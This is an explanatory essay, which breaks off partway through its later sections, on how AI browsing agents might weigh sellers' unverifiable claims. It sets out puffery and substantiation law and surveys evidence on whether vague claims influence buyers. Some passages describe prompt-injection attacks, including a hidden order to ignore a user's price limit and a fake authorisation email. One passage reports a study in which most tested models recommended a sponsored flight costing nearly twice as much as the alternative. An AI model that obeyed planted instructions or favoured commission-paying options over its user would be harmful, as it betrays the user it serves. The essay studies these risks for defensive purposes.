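# How AI Browsing Agents Should Weigh Unverifiable Commercial Claims: Puffery Law, Its Limits and the Evidence

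## What commercial claims does a browsing agent meet, and why are they hard to weigh?

A browsing agent is a language model that reads web pages or search results and then recommends, chooses or buys something for a user. It may compare hotels, find a flight or order a replacement kettle. Much of the text it relies on comes from people with something to sell, so the facts it needs, such as a price or a delivery date, are mixed with praise, and the agent often cannot check either. Advertising law has long distinguished puffery from objective claims. Puffery is sales talk so vague or exaggerated that the law assumes no reasonable buyer relies on it. An objective claim is one that evidence could in principle prove true or false, and the seller must hold proof of it. Courts and regulators drew this distinction to decide what sellers may publish, and it is not obvious whether an agent can also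 use it to decide how much to believe.

Suppose a user asks for headphones that cost less than $150 and run for at least 30 hours on one charge. The agent opens a shop's product page and finds these lines among the photographs and specifications:

- "the most immersive sound you will ever hear"
- "40-hour battery"
- "recommended by audio experts"
- "chosen by over 100,000 customers"
- "only a few left"

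Only the battery line bears directly on the user's request. The other four could still change the recommendation, because several models will probably meet both conditions and the agent has to choose among them.

### How a page reaches the model

An agent works in a loop, which *GapLeak* (2026), a study of privacy risks in web agents, divides into observing, planning and acting. Software captures the browser's current state and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model picks the next action, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a browser automation tool carries it out. The page changes, and the loop repeats until the agent completes the task. Simpler assistants only retrieve and summarise pages. The difference matters little for the headphones, because both kinds of system read the seller's text before recommending anything.

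The capture can be text, an image or both. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a security paper on agentic browsers such as Perplexity's Comet, describes how each works. The text version comes from the page's code and its accessibility tree, a structured outline of the page that screen readers for blind users also use. The software numbers every element on the page, and the model outputs an action and a number, such as an instruction to click element 1582. With an image, the model has to find the screen coordinates of the element to click. The agent in *WebOperator* (2025) receives the accessibility tree as flattened text. If the whole tree is too long for the model, the agent receives only the part visible on the screen and must scroll for the rest.

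Flattening removes cues that people use without thinking. A shopper sees that a box with a coloured border is an advertisement and that the table below it is a specification. In flattened text the two appear as consecutive lines, and the only thing distinguishing them may be a word such as "Sponsored", if the site supplied one. Some advertising disappears altogether. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, built a working copy of an Austrian news site, filled it with banners, videos and pop-ups, and sent agents through it on ten tasks such as taking out a subscription. The agents that read the page's code never clicked side banners that consisted of a linked image without a button. Purely visual advertising therefore has little influence on agents of this sort. Most of what reaches them is text, such as product descriptions, search snippets, customer reviews and button labels.

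A language model has no built-in separation between the user's request, the shop's description, a stranger's review and a paid placement. It receives them as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, contrasts this with a database, where programmers can force the engine to keep commands apart from the data they handle. In a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around outside content, which makes some attacks harder, but David C points out that the model itself still lacks the distinction they mark. Even a perfect marker would show only where the headphone page begins and ends, and the agent would still have to decide how much weight to give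 the page's claim of a "40-hour battery".

### Advertising that already reaches agents

Some companies now place paid content where agents will read it. Besides web pages, agents read the output of external tools, such as a product search or a travel database. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard under which an agent calls a server and adds its reply to the text the model reads. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched those replies for advertisements. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 public server addresses, of which 101,363 answered and listed what they offered. They then sent test queries to tools that only read data, and used language models with a fixed set of definitions to decide which suspicious results were advertising. They found evidence of advertising at 579 addresses, or 0.57% of those that answered. Of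 these, 226 returned ads in reply to the test queries.

That is a small share, and much of it is mild. Where the researchers could trace an ad to the server's owner, it was usually an affiliate link, which earns the owner a commission and may be attached to a result that would have appeared anyway. They traced sponsored items inserted by the owner to only nine servers. Such items can change what the agent sees and in what order. But the count is a minimum, because another 159,724 addresses required a login and the researchers could not see what their users see. The survey also covered only tool servers, not the far more numerous ordinary shop pages.

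Disclosure was sparse. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label and 30.0% named the advertiser. Pouryousef and colleagues also checked for three other elements from American and European guidance (the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship behind it, and a separation from unpaid results), and 42.2% of the ads had none of the five. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination. When the researchers kept the topic the same but added an intention to buy, the tools returned substantially different ads, but disclosure was just as sparse.

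An advertising label would help less in a tool's reply than it does on a screen. Disclosure rules rely on a person seeing the label next to the advertisement, but the model may drop or reword the label before the user reads an answer.

### Orders, sponsors and claims

Commercial text can lead an agent astray in several ways, and the remedies differ. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides an order in a page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an apartment listing whose author has planted text to make the agent choose it regardless of what the user wanted. On the headphone page, the equivalent would be a hidden line telling the agent to forget the $150 limit and buy at once. An agent should take no orders from a page. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, classes search results and tool outputs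 as "conversational inputs" and treats any instruction inside them as information. It is hard to get a model to follow this rule every time, and David C thinks nobody will probably ever prevent such attacks completely.

Pressure can also come from the company that deploys the agent, which Anthropic calls the operator. Operators usually instruct the model through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. Anthropic wants Claude to treat these roughly as an employee treats a manager's instructions, so the model has some reason to comply. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as flight-booking assistants, using a system prompt that encouraged but did not strictly require them to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice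 as much as the alternative. The models could see both fares and no web page had deceived them, so the conflict was over whose interests to serve.

The line "40-hour battery" fits neither description. It contains no order, and nobody with authority over the agent wrote it. It is a possibly true statement from a party who gains if the agent believes it. An agent that resists every hidden order and serves only its user must still decide how much to believe that line. It cannot discard everything sellers write, because the battery figure the user needs may appear nowhere else.

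Existing guidance offers little help with this. Anthropic asks for good judgement and for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites", which leaves open how sceptical to be when a respectable shop praises its own products. Security measures do not resolve this either. OpenAI notes that its safeguards to stop an agent from leaking a user's data through web links do not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

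The boundary between orders and claims is blurred. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. One attack, which worked half the time in testing, was a friendly office email about restructuring materials that mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve and process employee profiles. The statement about authorisation was a false factual claim, but it had the effect of an order. OpenAI concludes that detecting such attacks is as hard as detecting lies, often without the necessary context. The distinction is still useful for the headphones, because a planted order makes the agent pursue something other than the user's request, while a false battery figure misleads the agent about which product satisfies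 that request.

### What an agent can check

Economists classify goods by how easily a buyer can test what the seller says about them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. They record two usages of "credence goods". One concerns expert services such as car repair, where the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. The other concerns facts about how a product was made or obtained, such as whether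 fishermen caught the tuna by dolphin-friendly methods, which the buyer cannot tell from the tuna itself. The second usage is closer to the claims on a shop page.

A product usually has qualities of all three kinds. The price of the headphones is a search quality, which the agent can confirm at checkout. Comfort is an experience quality. Whether the factory paid its workers properly is a credence quality for nearly all buyers.

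*Regulation of Information and Advertising* (Rubin, 2008) lists among the main conclusions of the economic literature that deception is most likely, and does most harm, with credence goods, where claims are hardest to check. Buyers do not seem to be correspondingly more suspicious of these claims. In *Consumer Skepticism of Advertising Claims*, Ford, Smith and Swasy (1990) found that adult consumers doubted claims about experience qualities more than claims about search qualities, and subjective claims more than objective ones. The experiment did not support the further prediction that people would doubt credence claims more than experience claims. One such result does not prove that there is no difference, but it gives no reason to assume that human readers, whose writing language models learn from, are most wary of the claims that are hardest to check.

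Which of these categories a claim falls into depends on who is checking it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may face no credence problem, such as a patient with medical training who can judge whether a treatment is necessary. They also cite Swiss evidence that an average person was a third more likely than a physician, or a member of a physician's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. This gap is consistent with surgeons recommending fewer needless operations to people who can check, though other differences between doctors and their patients might explain part of it.

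A claim is unverifiable here when the agent cannot check it during the task with the sources and tools it has, even if someone else could. A buyer can test a claimed 40-hour battery life by wearing the headphones for a working week, but an agent confined to the product page cannot check it. With a search tool, the agent may find a laboratory test of the battery within a minute. Similarly, an agent that must answer immediately cannot check "Only a few left", but it may learn something about the stock if it can add twenty pairs to the basket or come back the next day.

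An agent that has the tools to check a claim may not use them. In the news-site experiment of Nitu and colleagues, no agent scrolled further than two screens down, and the agents tended to stop at the first acceptable option. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash), so the two-screen figure is out of date. But there is still a limit to how much an agent can check, because each additional page takes time and computation, and users don't want an agent to investigate every descriptive claim before a $150 purchase.

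An agent that reads "Recommended by audio experts" could search for the experts, but the line names none, and a failed search would leave it unsure whether they do not exist or merely did not publish. "Chosen by over 100,000 customers" is a factual claim that the company's sales records would settle, but the agent cannot see them. No records could settle "the most immersive sound you will ever hear", because nobody has defined how to measure immersion and the claim covers everything the buyer will hear in the future. All three claims may end up equally unverifiable for the agent, but a regulator, who can demand the seller's files, could check the sales figure and still have no way to check the boast about sound.

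## How does the law separate puffery from claims that need proof?

A regulator who looks at the headphone page does not begin by testing the headphones. In the United States the work runs roughly in this order:

1. Decide what an ordinary member of the audience would take the line to mean, given everything around it.
2. Ask whether evidence could show that meaning to be true or false. If it could not, the line is opinion or puffery, and the matter normally ends there.
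3. If it could, find out what proof the seller held when it published the line.
4. Ask whether the line was likely to affect what people bought.

These steps, which no statute lists, summarize two policy statements from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices advertising, and court decisions in lawsuits between competing companies. The hardest part is working out what a claim means, because the same words can be puffery on one page and a factual claim on another.

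### What the FTC counts as deceptive

American law forbids "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without defining them. The FTC (1983) defined them in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee that drew together decades of decided cases. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are behaving reasonably, and if the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertisement actually misled anyone.

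The law judges an advertisement by how reasonable consumers would understand it, which protects sellers from the most foolish misreadings. An American bakery can sell "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an advertisement is deceptive if it misleads even "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers, and if a line has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. The FTC also judges the advertisement as a whole. Correct information in the text may not make up for a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

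If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It takes into account that terminally ill people may be especially ready to believe an exaggerated promise of a cure. It judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. These groups are only examples, and the statement does not settle whether software that shops for someone could also count as a group.

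The FTC generally does not pursue subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. It may pursue an opinion that the speaker does not hold, one that misstates the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or one that readers would reasonably take for a statement of fact. It generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because the common law generally lets buyers rely on experts. For example, a customer who calls a pair of headphones "comfortable" has given an opinion, but an audio engineer who calls their sound "accurate" has probably stated a fact for legal purposes.

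The FTC also generally ignores puffing, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Since this depends on how the audience reacts, nobody can list words that are always safe. In a 1978 case, the company Jay Norris argued that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" in its advertising was puffery. The Commission accepted that people call things miracles without meaning it literally. But it reasoned that the phrase, appearing among grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, would make consumers readier to believe that this antenna was superior to others. That was a prediction about consumers' reactions, and critics complain that regulators and judges often guess at what consumers believe.

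The kind of product also matters. The FTC examines a case closely before bringing it if the product is cheap, bought often and easy for buyers to judge. A company that sells bad chewing gum loses the customer's next purchase, so it gains little by lying. Economists expect the least deception where buyers can check most easily, and the FTC's policy rests on a similar idea. The policy is not an exemption, though, and would hardly help a seller of $150 headphones, which most people replace only every few years.

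Arguing that a claim is immaterial seldom helps an advertiser much against the FTC. The agency presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, and it considers information about durability, performance or quality likely to be material. It also infers that an implied claim is material if evidence shows that the seller intended to make it.

### Proof before publication

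A seller needs substantiation for any objective claim. The FTC (1984) reasons that such a claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. "40-hour battery" therefore implies both that the battery runs for 40 hours and that the seller has a reasonable basis for the figure. Consumers would rely less on the claim if they knew the seller had no such basis, so a seller who publishes the figure without one deceives them about the basis, even if the battery does run for 40 hours.

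A company can therefore break the law with a true statement, because it must have proof when it publishes the claim. If it claims 40 hours on a guess and happens to be right, a test that it runs afterwards does not undo the violation. In practice, the FTC thinks a formal complaint is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true, and it may also use such evidence to narrow the order it imposes.

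How much proof the seller needs varies. Where the advertisement does not itself refer to some level of support, and nothing else shows what consumers expect, the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the proof
- the amount of proof that experts in the field consider reasonable

The FTC gives no formula for combining these factors. They suggest that the battery figure needs only modest evidence. A laboratory can run a pair of headphones flat in two days using a method engineers already know, and a false figure would cause the buyer only some annoyance. If the page also promised that the headphones prevent hearing loss, a false promise could leave buyers with permanent damage, and hearing specialists would expect careful studies of people who had worn the product. Both are objective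 claims, but the seller would need far stronger evidence for the second, possibly a clinical trial rather than a bench test.

Establishment claims fall under a stricter rule. A seller who writes "tests prove", "doctors recommend" or "studies show" must hold at least the support it has advertised, and weighing costs against benefits cannot lower that requirement. An engineer's well-founded estimate might be a reasonable basis for "40-hour battery", but it would not be enough for "tests prove a 40-hour battery", because the seller has told buyers that tests exist. An advertisement can also make an establishment claim without any such phrase. The FTC cites its 1981 decision about the painkiller Anacin, in which it found that many advertisements gave the impression that science had proved the product superior, although they hardly used the word "established".

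Unless the seller chooses to publish this evidence, a shopper or an AI agent knows only that it should exist. The FTC asks individual companies for it through non-public requests and expects to announce such investigations only rarely before they end.

### How a boast turns into a claim

Competitors can also sue under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. They generally have a harder task than the FTC because they must show that a statement is false or misleading, and an advertiser's lack of evidence does not by itself prove that. In the much-cited case *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), Pizza Hut sued over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A jury found the slogan deceptive, and the trial court barred Papa John's from using "better" to describe its ingredients or pizza and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75. The Fifth Circuit, a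 federal appeals court, reversed the judgment.

The court looked first at the slogan alone. For this purpose, a statement of fact is a specific and measurable claim that someone could prove false, or one that people would reasonably take as objective fact. Puffery comes in at least two forms. One is exaggerated boasting that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on. The other is a general claim of superiority so vague that it expresses only an opinion. The court called "Better Pizza" the epitome of exaggerated boasting, but the phrase is too mild to fit that description easily. The court's reasoning, that nobody can quantify "better" in matters of taste, fits the second form more closely. It took the same view of "Better Ingredients", and did not see how combining the two opinions in one slogan could make a statement of fact.

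But Papa John's had also run advertisements that compared ingredients, with the slogan at or near the end of each. It said that it made its sauce from fresh, vine-ripened tomatoes, while competitors used remanufactured paste. It also said that it made its dough with filtered water, while the "biggest chain" used tap water, and that it gave the yeast several days to work. Pizza Hut did not dispute these facts but argued that they made no difference to the pizza. The evidence supported this. The two sauces had essentially the same consistency and water content by the time they went on the pizza, and the different dough methods produced no measurable difference.

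The Fifth Circuit accepted the jury's finding that these advertisements were misleading, and held that they had changed the slogan's meaning. A reasonable consumer who saw them would take the slogan to mean that Papa John's pizza was better because of the tomatoes, the fresh dough and the filtered water, a claim that evidence could contradict.

Pizza Hut still lost, because it could not show that the misleading message was material. Courts assume that a literally false statement misled people, but when a statement is true but misleading, the competitor must bring evidence that it tended to influence purchases. The trial court had excluded Pizza Hut's survey about the slogan, and its two other surveys concerned taste-test advertisements that the jury had cleared. A study by Papa John's found that 48% of respondents believed it had better ingredients than other national chains, but they might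 have formed that belief by eating the pizza. Pizza Hut also argued that Papa John's executives had wanted to create this impression, but the court knew of no precedent for treating that intention as evidence that consumers had relied on the message. The FTC, under its 1983 statement, would have inferred materiality from the same intention, so the agency may find an advertisement unlawful even if it survives a competitor's lawsuit.

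Comparisons with other products are particularly likely to fail to qualify as puffery. *The Best Explanation and Update on Puffery You Will Ever Read* (Colaizzi, Crook and colleagues, 2017) argues that direct comparisons are almost always measurable at some level. It cites Dyson's claim that a vacuum cleaner had "twice the suction of any other vacuum", which stopped being true when its competitor SharkNinja launched a stronger machine. Dyson said it had made reasonable efforts to withdraw the claim, but the court held that good faith was no defence. Colaizzi and colleagues represented SharkNinja in that case, so they may favour a strict rule. They also report a case that the advertiser won, over an energy drink commercial in which a man disproved the theory of relativity, swam the English Channel and found Bigfoot within five hours. The man also claimed to have beaten a Hacky Sack record,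 and the record's holder sued. The holder lost because the court thought the exaggeration was an obvious joke.

Courts sometimes treat even checkable claims as puffery. Uber advertised that its background checks were "often more rigorous" than the requirements for taxi drivers. New York City required its taxi drivers to give fingerprints, obtain medical clearance and take a drug test, and Uber's check included none of these. Anyone could have compared the two lists, but Colaizzi and colleagues recount that a federal court treated the line as boastful puffery, partly because of the word "often". An agent that assumed nobody can check what a court would call puffery would have been wrong about Uber's claim.

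A seller can also lose the puffery defence by backing its claim with money. Lawyers often trace puffery to *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the English Court of Appeal decided against the seller in 1892. The company sold a device for inhaling carbolic acid vapour and offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using it three times a day for two weeks. Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and claimed the reward. The company replied that the offer was a "mere puff", but the same advertisement said it had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank to show its sincerity. Lord Justice Lindley could see no purpose in that sentence except to rule out the suggestion that the offer meant nothing. Lord Justice Bowen asked how an ordinary person would read the advertisement, much as the FTC does now, and added that an extravagant promise can still bind the person who makes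 it.

*Carlill* concerned whether a promise was binding, not whether a description was true. But the deposit changed how readers would understand the reward, as the tomatoes later did with "better". If the headphone shop wrote "the most immersive sound you will ever hear, or your money back", buyers could hold it to the refund, but they would know no more about the sound. The FTC does not accept a money-back guarantee as a defence to deceptive advertising.

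### Praise from someone else

People tend to give more weight to praise that seems to come from someone other than the seller. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies the law to such praise, which it calls an endorsement. The guides are not binding, but a company that ignores them risks an enforcement case. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and a seller may not use one to make a claim that would be deceptive coming from the seller itself. If the page quotes a customer whose headphones ran for 50 hours, readers will probably take this as typical, so the seller must either have evidence that buyers generally get 50 hours or state clearly what buyers generally get. The testimonial does not count as scientific evidence for either figure.

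Expert endorsements must meet a stricter standard. Anyone an advertisement presents as an expert must have relevant expertise and must have used it to examine or test the product as thoroughly as experts in that field normally would. An advertisement that has an "engineer" praise a car is deceptive if the engineer's field is chemical engineering. If the endorsement implies a comparison with other products, the expert must have made that comparison. An organisation that endorses a product must decide by a process that fairly reflects its members' collective judgement.

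Sellers and endorsers must also disclose any connection between them, such as payment, free products or a family tie, that the audience would not expect and that might affect how much it believes the endorsement. Disclosure is not always enough. In one FTC example, a website ranks wireless headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher places. The site is deceptive even if it discloses the payments, because they determine the ranking. If it earned only affiliate commissions that did not affect the ranking, a clear disclosure would be enough. A manufacturer that pays customers for reviews only if they are positive also deceives readers, even if it discloses the payments.

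Disguised advertising raises the same concern about the source. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015), an advertisement made to look like news, an independent review or an ordinary search result is deceptive even if every claim about the product is true, because readers would have discounted those claims had they known who was making them. The agency has brought such cases for decades. In 1989 it challenged a television advertisement for sunglasses that was presented as a consumer programme, with investigative reporters asking whether the product was an innovation or a "rip-off". A prominent, plainly worded label can prevent the deception, but only if it appears with the advertisement rather than after readers click through.

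The FTC makes an exception for product placement. If a film shows a branded drink because the maker paid for it, but makes no objective claim about the drink, the FTC reasons that the audience usually doesn't need to know about the payment, because there is no claim that viewers would believe more strongly if they didn't know about it. The FTC therefore assumes that mere exposure, like puffery, gives people nothing to rely on.

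### European and British rules

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) governs how businesses advertise and sell to consumers. It resembles the American rules, with an "average consumer" in place of the reasonable one. It also permits puffery, as the "common and legitimate advertising practice" of exaggerating or making statements that are not meant literally. This exception appears in the paragraph on consumers who are vulnerable through age, infirmity or credulity, presumably so that an obvious joke does not become unlawful because a child might believe it. As in the pizza case, accurate information can still mislead through its presentation. A trader can also mislead by failing to make its commercial intent clear.

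The directive requires member states to let courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader has none or too little. A European seller without proof therefore gets into difficulty under the directive once a court or authority asks for it, whereas an American seller breaks the law as soon as it publishes the claim without proof. A careful company would keep the same evidence on file in either place.

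In Britain, advertisers also follow the CAP Code. The Committee of Advertising Practice writes it, and the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulatory body, enforces it. The code allows obvious exaggeration that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, provided that it does not materially mislead. Advertisers must hold documentary proof before they publish claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective and that evidence could support. This timing requirement is closer to the FTC's than to the directive's. Britain's statutory rules on unfair commercial practices, which began as its version of the directive, are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

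The EU no longer treats vague environmental claims like other vague praise in advertising. *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) confirms that new limits have applied since 27 September 2026. Sellers may no longer use generic environmental claims such as "environmentally friendly" unless they can back them up with "recognised excellent environmental performance", which a product can show by meeting the standards of the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent. The amended directive defines a claim as generic if it is not part of a sustainability label and the seller does not specify it clearly and prominently in the same medium.

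The EU bans generic environmental claims because they are vague, whereas elsewhere vagueness helps the seller because a claim with no definite meaning can't be disproved. A shop can call its headphones "eco-friendly" only if their environmental performance is at the level of an official ecolabel, but to write "casing made from 80% recycled plastic" it needs only evidence of the plastic. Before the rules applied, Gros (2026) reported in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies would have no clear way to prove green claims. That is too strong for products covered by an official ecolabel, but it does describe a gap. The EU had planned a separate directive on green claims, but according to Segal it effectively paused that plan in 2025 over the burden on small businesses and has not returned to it.

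### Sorting the headphone page

"The most immersive sound you will ever hear" is puffery, a subjective boast that no evidence could prove or disprove. It is no more definite than "the most advanced home gaming system in the universe", which was held to be puffery in an earlier ruling that the Fifth Circuit cited. If the shop added a chart on which its headphones beat three competitors in a laboratory test of "immersion", the chart would give "immersive" a factual meaning, as the sauce and dough advertisements did for "better". The shop would then need to show that the tested difference was real and mattered to listeners.

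"40-hour battery" is an objective, express claim about performance, so the FTC would presume it material. Its meaning is harder to settle, because headphones may run for 40 hours at low volume with noise cancellation off but for 25 hours as most people use them. If a significant minority of reasonable buyers expect 40 hours in normal use, a low-volume test with noise cancellation off does not support the claim as they understand it.

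"Recommended by audio experts" is an establishment claim, nearly identical to the FTC's example of "doctors recommend". The seller must be able to point to at least two audio experts who properly examined these headphones and still recommend them. Praise from its own sales staff would not be enough. If one of the experts receives a share of the sales, the FTC would expect the seller to disclose this on the page, because buyers do not normally assume such an arrangement.

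"Chosen by over 100,000 customers" is objective too, but the seller has to count the right sales. Pairs that a phone company gave away with its handsets should probably not count, because a reader would take "chosen" to mean that people picked the product. Some readers may also infer that most of those customers were satisfied. If that inference is reasonable, the FTC expects the seller to have evidence of satisfaction beyond its sales records. The smoke ball company similarly advertised that it had sold many thousands of balls during the last epidemic and that no user was known to have caught the disease.

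A shopper will reasonably understand "only a few left" as a statement about stock, even though it looks vague. If the warehouse holds 5,000 pairs, the statement is false. European Union law forbids traders to mislead consumers about availability, and a warning of scarcity is plainly meant to hurry the purchase. A stock count would prove the claim only for a short time, since it could be true in the morning and false after an afternoon delivery. Dyson's experience suggests that an American court would not excuse a seller who had meant to update the page.

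## Do people really ignore puffery?

Courts assume that reasonable buyers do not rely on puffery, and an agent that disregards whatever a court would call puffery adopts that assumption. In *On Puffery*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet argues that judges have no evidence for it. In her view, "puffery" is the name for claims that courts decline to rule on, and it does not show which claims consumers disregard.

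Judges seldom see evidence on whether people ignore puffery, because once they classify a claim as puffery they don't need any. *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (Hoffman, 2006) describes a dispute over the slogan "America's Favorite Pasta". A competitor's survey found that a substantial minority of consumers took "favorite pasta" to mean the number one brand, or at least a national brand, and neither was true. In 2004 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to use the survey. It looked up "favorite" in a dictionary, found nothing falsifiable in the definition, and upheld the puffery defence.

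### Rules that make sense only if puffery works

White sugar is 99.9% sucrose whoever refines it, so companies that sell it have little to compete on except price and the praise in their advertising. In 1977 the California and Hawaiian Sugar Company (C&H) accepted an FTC order not to call its cane sugar superior to or different from other sugar without proof of a difference that consumers could notice or benefit from. Its competitors could keep boasting, and one ran a taste test in which a grandmotherly woman said, "It's not the same."

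C&H later asked the FTC to relax the order, and *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1995) records C&H's figures. In 1988 C&H and American Crystal each had a little over 30% of the Minneapolis market. American Crystal then began advertising its sugar as superior, and its share rose to 55% while C&H's fell to 18%. The FTC agreed to require proof only for claims of objective differences in health, safety, nutritional quality or purity, so C&H could, like everyone else, say that its sugar "tastes best."

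Tushnet infers that if C&H needed puffery to compete, puffery was affecting what people bought. The sales figures support this only weakly. Commissioner Roscoe Starek agreed with relaxing the order but called the evidence of harm "selective and flimsy", because C&H had not ruled out changes in prices, coupons or the number of competitors. The beet sugar producers, who opposed the change, said that C&H's share in nine western states had risen from 49% in 1985 to 52% in 1993. The case is good evidence that sugar companies thought puffery sold sugar and that most of the commissioners took them seriously, but it does not show how much sugar puffery sold.

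Tushnet finds the same admission in the FTC's rule that paid endorsers disclose the payment, which applies even to someone who says only that a hair colour looks fabulous on her. If consumers ignored such praise, they would have no reason to care who paid for it. An audience member objected that people expect a seller to puff but take a stranger's praise as unbiased opinion. Tushnet replied that the words must still carry information, or the stranger's independence would add nothing. Both points seem right. The rule shows that vague praise can persuade when it seems to come from someone independent, but not how far it persuades when it plainly comes from the seller.

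For its guidelines on environmental marketing, the FTC also asked consumers what they read into vague claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly". Sixty-one percent took such claims to mean that the product was made from recycled materials, 59% that it was recyclable, 53% that it was biodegradable and 45% that it was non-toxic. Tushnet lists eight such meanings, and 27% of consumers inferred even the least common, that the product did no environmental harm. The FTC concluded that sellers should not make these claims without qualification, because they could hardly prove every reasonable interpretation.

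According to Tushnet, almost any court would act against an ordinary factual claim that deceived 25% of consumers, after subtracting the answers a control group would give anyway. The pasta company's competitor offered the same kind of evidence as the FTC's survey, but the court refused to consider it. The FTC's survey recorded what people understood, not what they believed or bought, but it is evidence against the idea that a vague claim conveys no factual message to readers.

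### The 1080p televisions

Two courts disagreed about whether "1080p", then the best available television picture format, was puffery. In California, a buyer complained in 2008 that Mitsubishi had wrongly sold his television as 1080p. The court thought the term meant something only to engineers and that the buyer had simply wanted a top-of-the-line set. "Top of the line" is classic puffery, so the court treated "1080p" as puffery too.

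Sony relied on that ruling when buyers sued it in Michigan. According to Tushnet, Sony's sets could not display a 1080p signal and converted a lesser one, which left visible flaws in the picture. In 2009 the Michigan court noted that Sony had printed the term on a specification sheet for consumers, which suggested it was more than puffery. After a hearing in September 2010, the court in *Date v. Sony Electronics, Incorporated et al* denied motions by Sony and a retailer to dismiss the case.

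Tushnet thinks the California court was wrong to ask what the buyer understood. People take statins without knowing why the drugs have that name, and can be harmed if the pills contain something else. An agent is in a better position than the California buyer, since it probably knows what 1080p means and can compare the claim with a manual. If it followed the court's reasoning, it would ignore one of the few claims on the page that it could check.

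### How a rule about checking became a rule about ignoring

Ivan Preston, a journalism professor who wrote the standard history of puffery, considers the modern doctrine a mistake. In Tushnet's summary of the history, nineteenth-century courts refused to help buyers who could easily have checked the seller's claims, but helped those who could not. Later courts turned this into a rule that consumers treat certain claims as meaningless.

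Browne, Hale and Cosgrove (2012), in *Legal Tolerance Toward the Business Lie and the Puffery Defense*, trace the idea back further. An English book on husbandry from 1534 advised that if a horse was tame and had been ridden, the buyer should beware. That was fair enough when the buyer could inspect the horse. In 1602 an English court told a buyer that trusting the seller's valuation of a property was his own "folly". Courts gradually dropped the condition that the buyer could inspect the goods. In 1889 the Massachusetts judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that it made no difference if the property was far away and the buyer had never seen it. In 1918 Learned Hand, a federal judge, wrote of talk that "no sensible man takes seriously".

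An agent would be borrowing the modern puffery rule, which leaves buyers to look after themselves when a claim is impossible to check. The old rule did so when checking was easy.

Hoffman thinks the courts are clear about their aim. They want to prevent what Hoffman calls "bad" consumption, in which people buy because they believe false facts that the seller stated or implied. Any other purchase counts as "good". Judges accept the puffery defence when they think a claim implied no false fact or nobody could have relied on it. In one case, a student chose a law school partly because its dean promised "friendly interaction" between students and professors. A professor then shouted at him for being unprepared. A jury found fraud, but the appeal court called the promise puffery and reversed the verdict.

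Someone who buys headphones because the word "immersive" put them in a good mood has therefore done nothing that the law tries to prevent. An agent asked to find the best pair under $150 has less latitude. If a pleasant adjective leads it to choose a worse pair, it has failed, even though nobody believed anything false.

Hoffman argues that judges are bad at predicting which claims will mislead, and proposes a presumption that puffery implies false facts on which buyers relied. A seller could rebut this presumption by showing that it did not intend to mislead, that most of the audience did not rely on the claim, or that the claim implied nothing false. Sellers would have to produce the supporting studies, which they can usually do more cheaply than buyers or courts.

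### What experiments and sales data show

Hoffman describes several early experiments. In 1980 Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll tested claims from national commercials and found that people believed 39.6% of the puffery on average. For example, 69% believed that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice". They believed only 11% of the further facts the commercials implied. In a second study, people believed the claim "fast and gentle" about as often as the claim that a medicine was the "brand children's doctors recommend most". American law requires no proof of the first claim but applies one of its strictest standards to the second.

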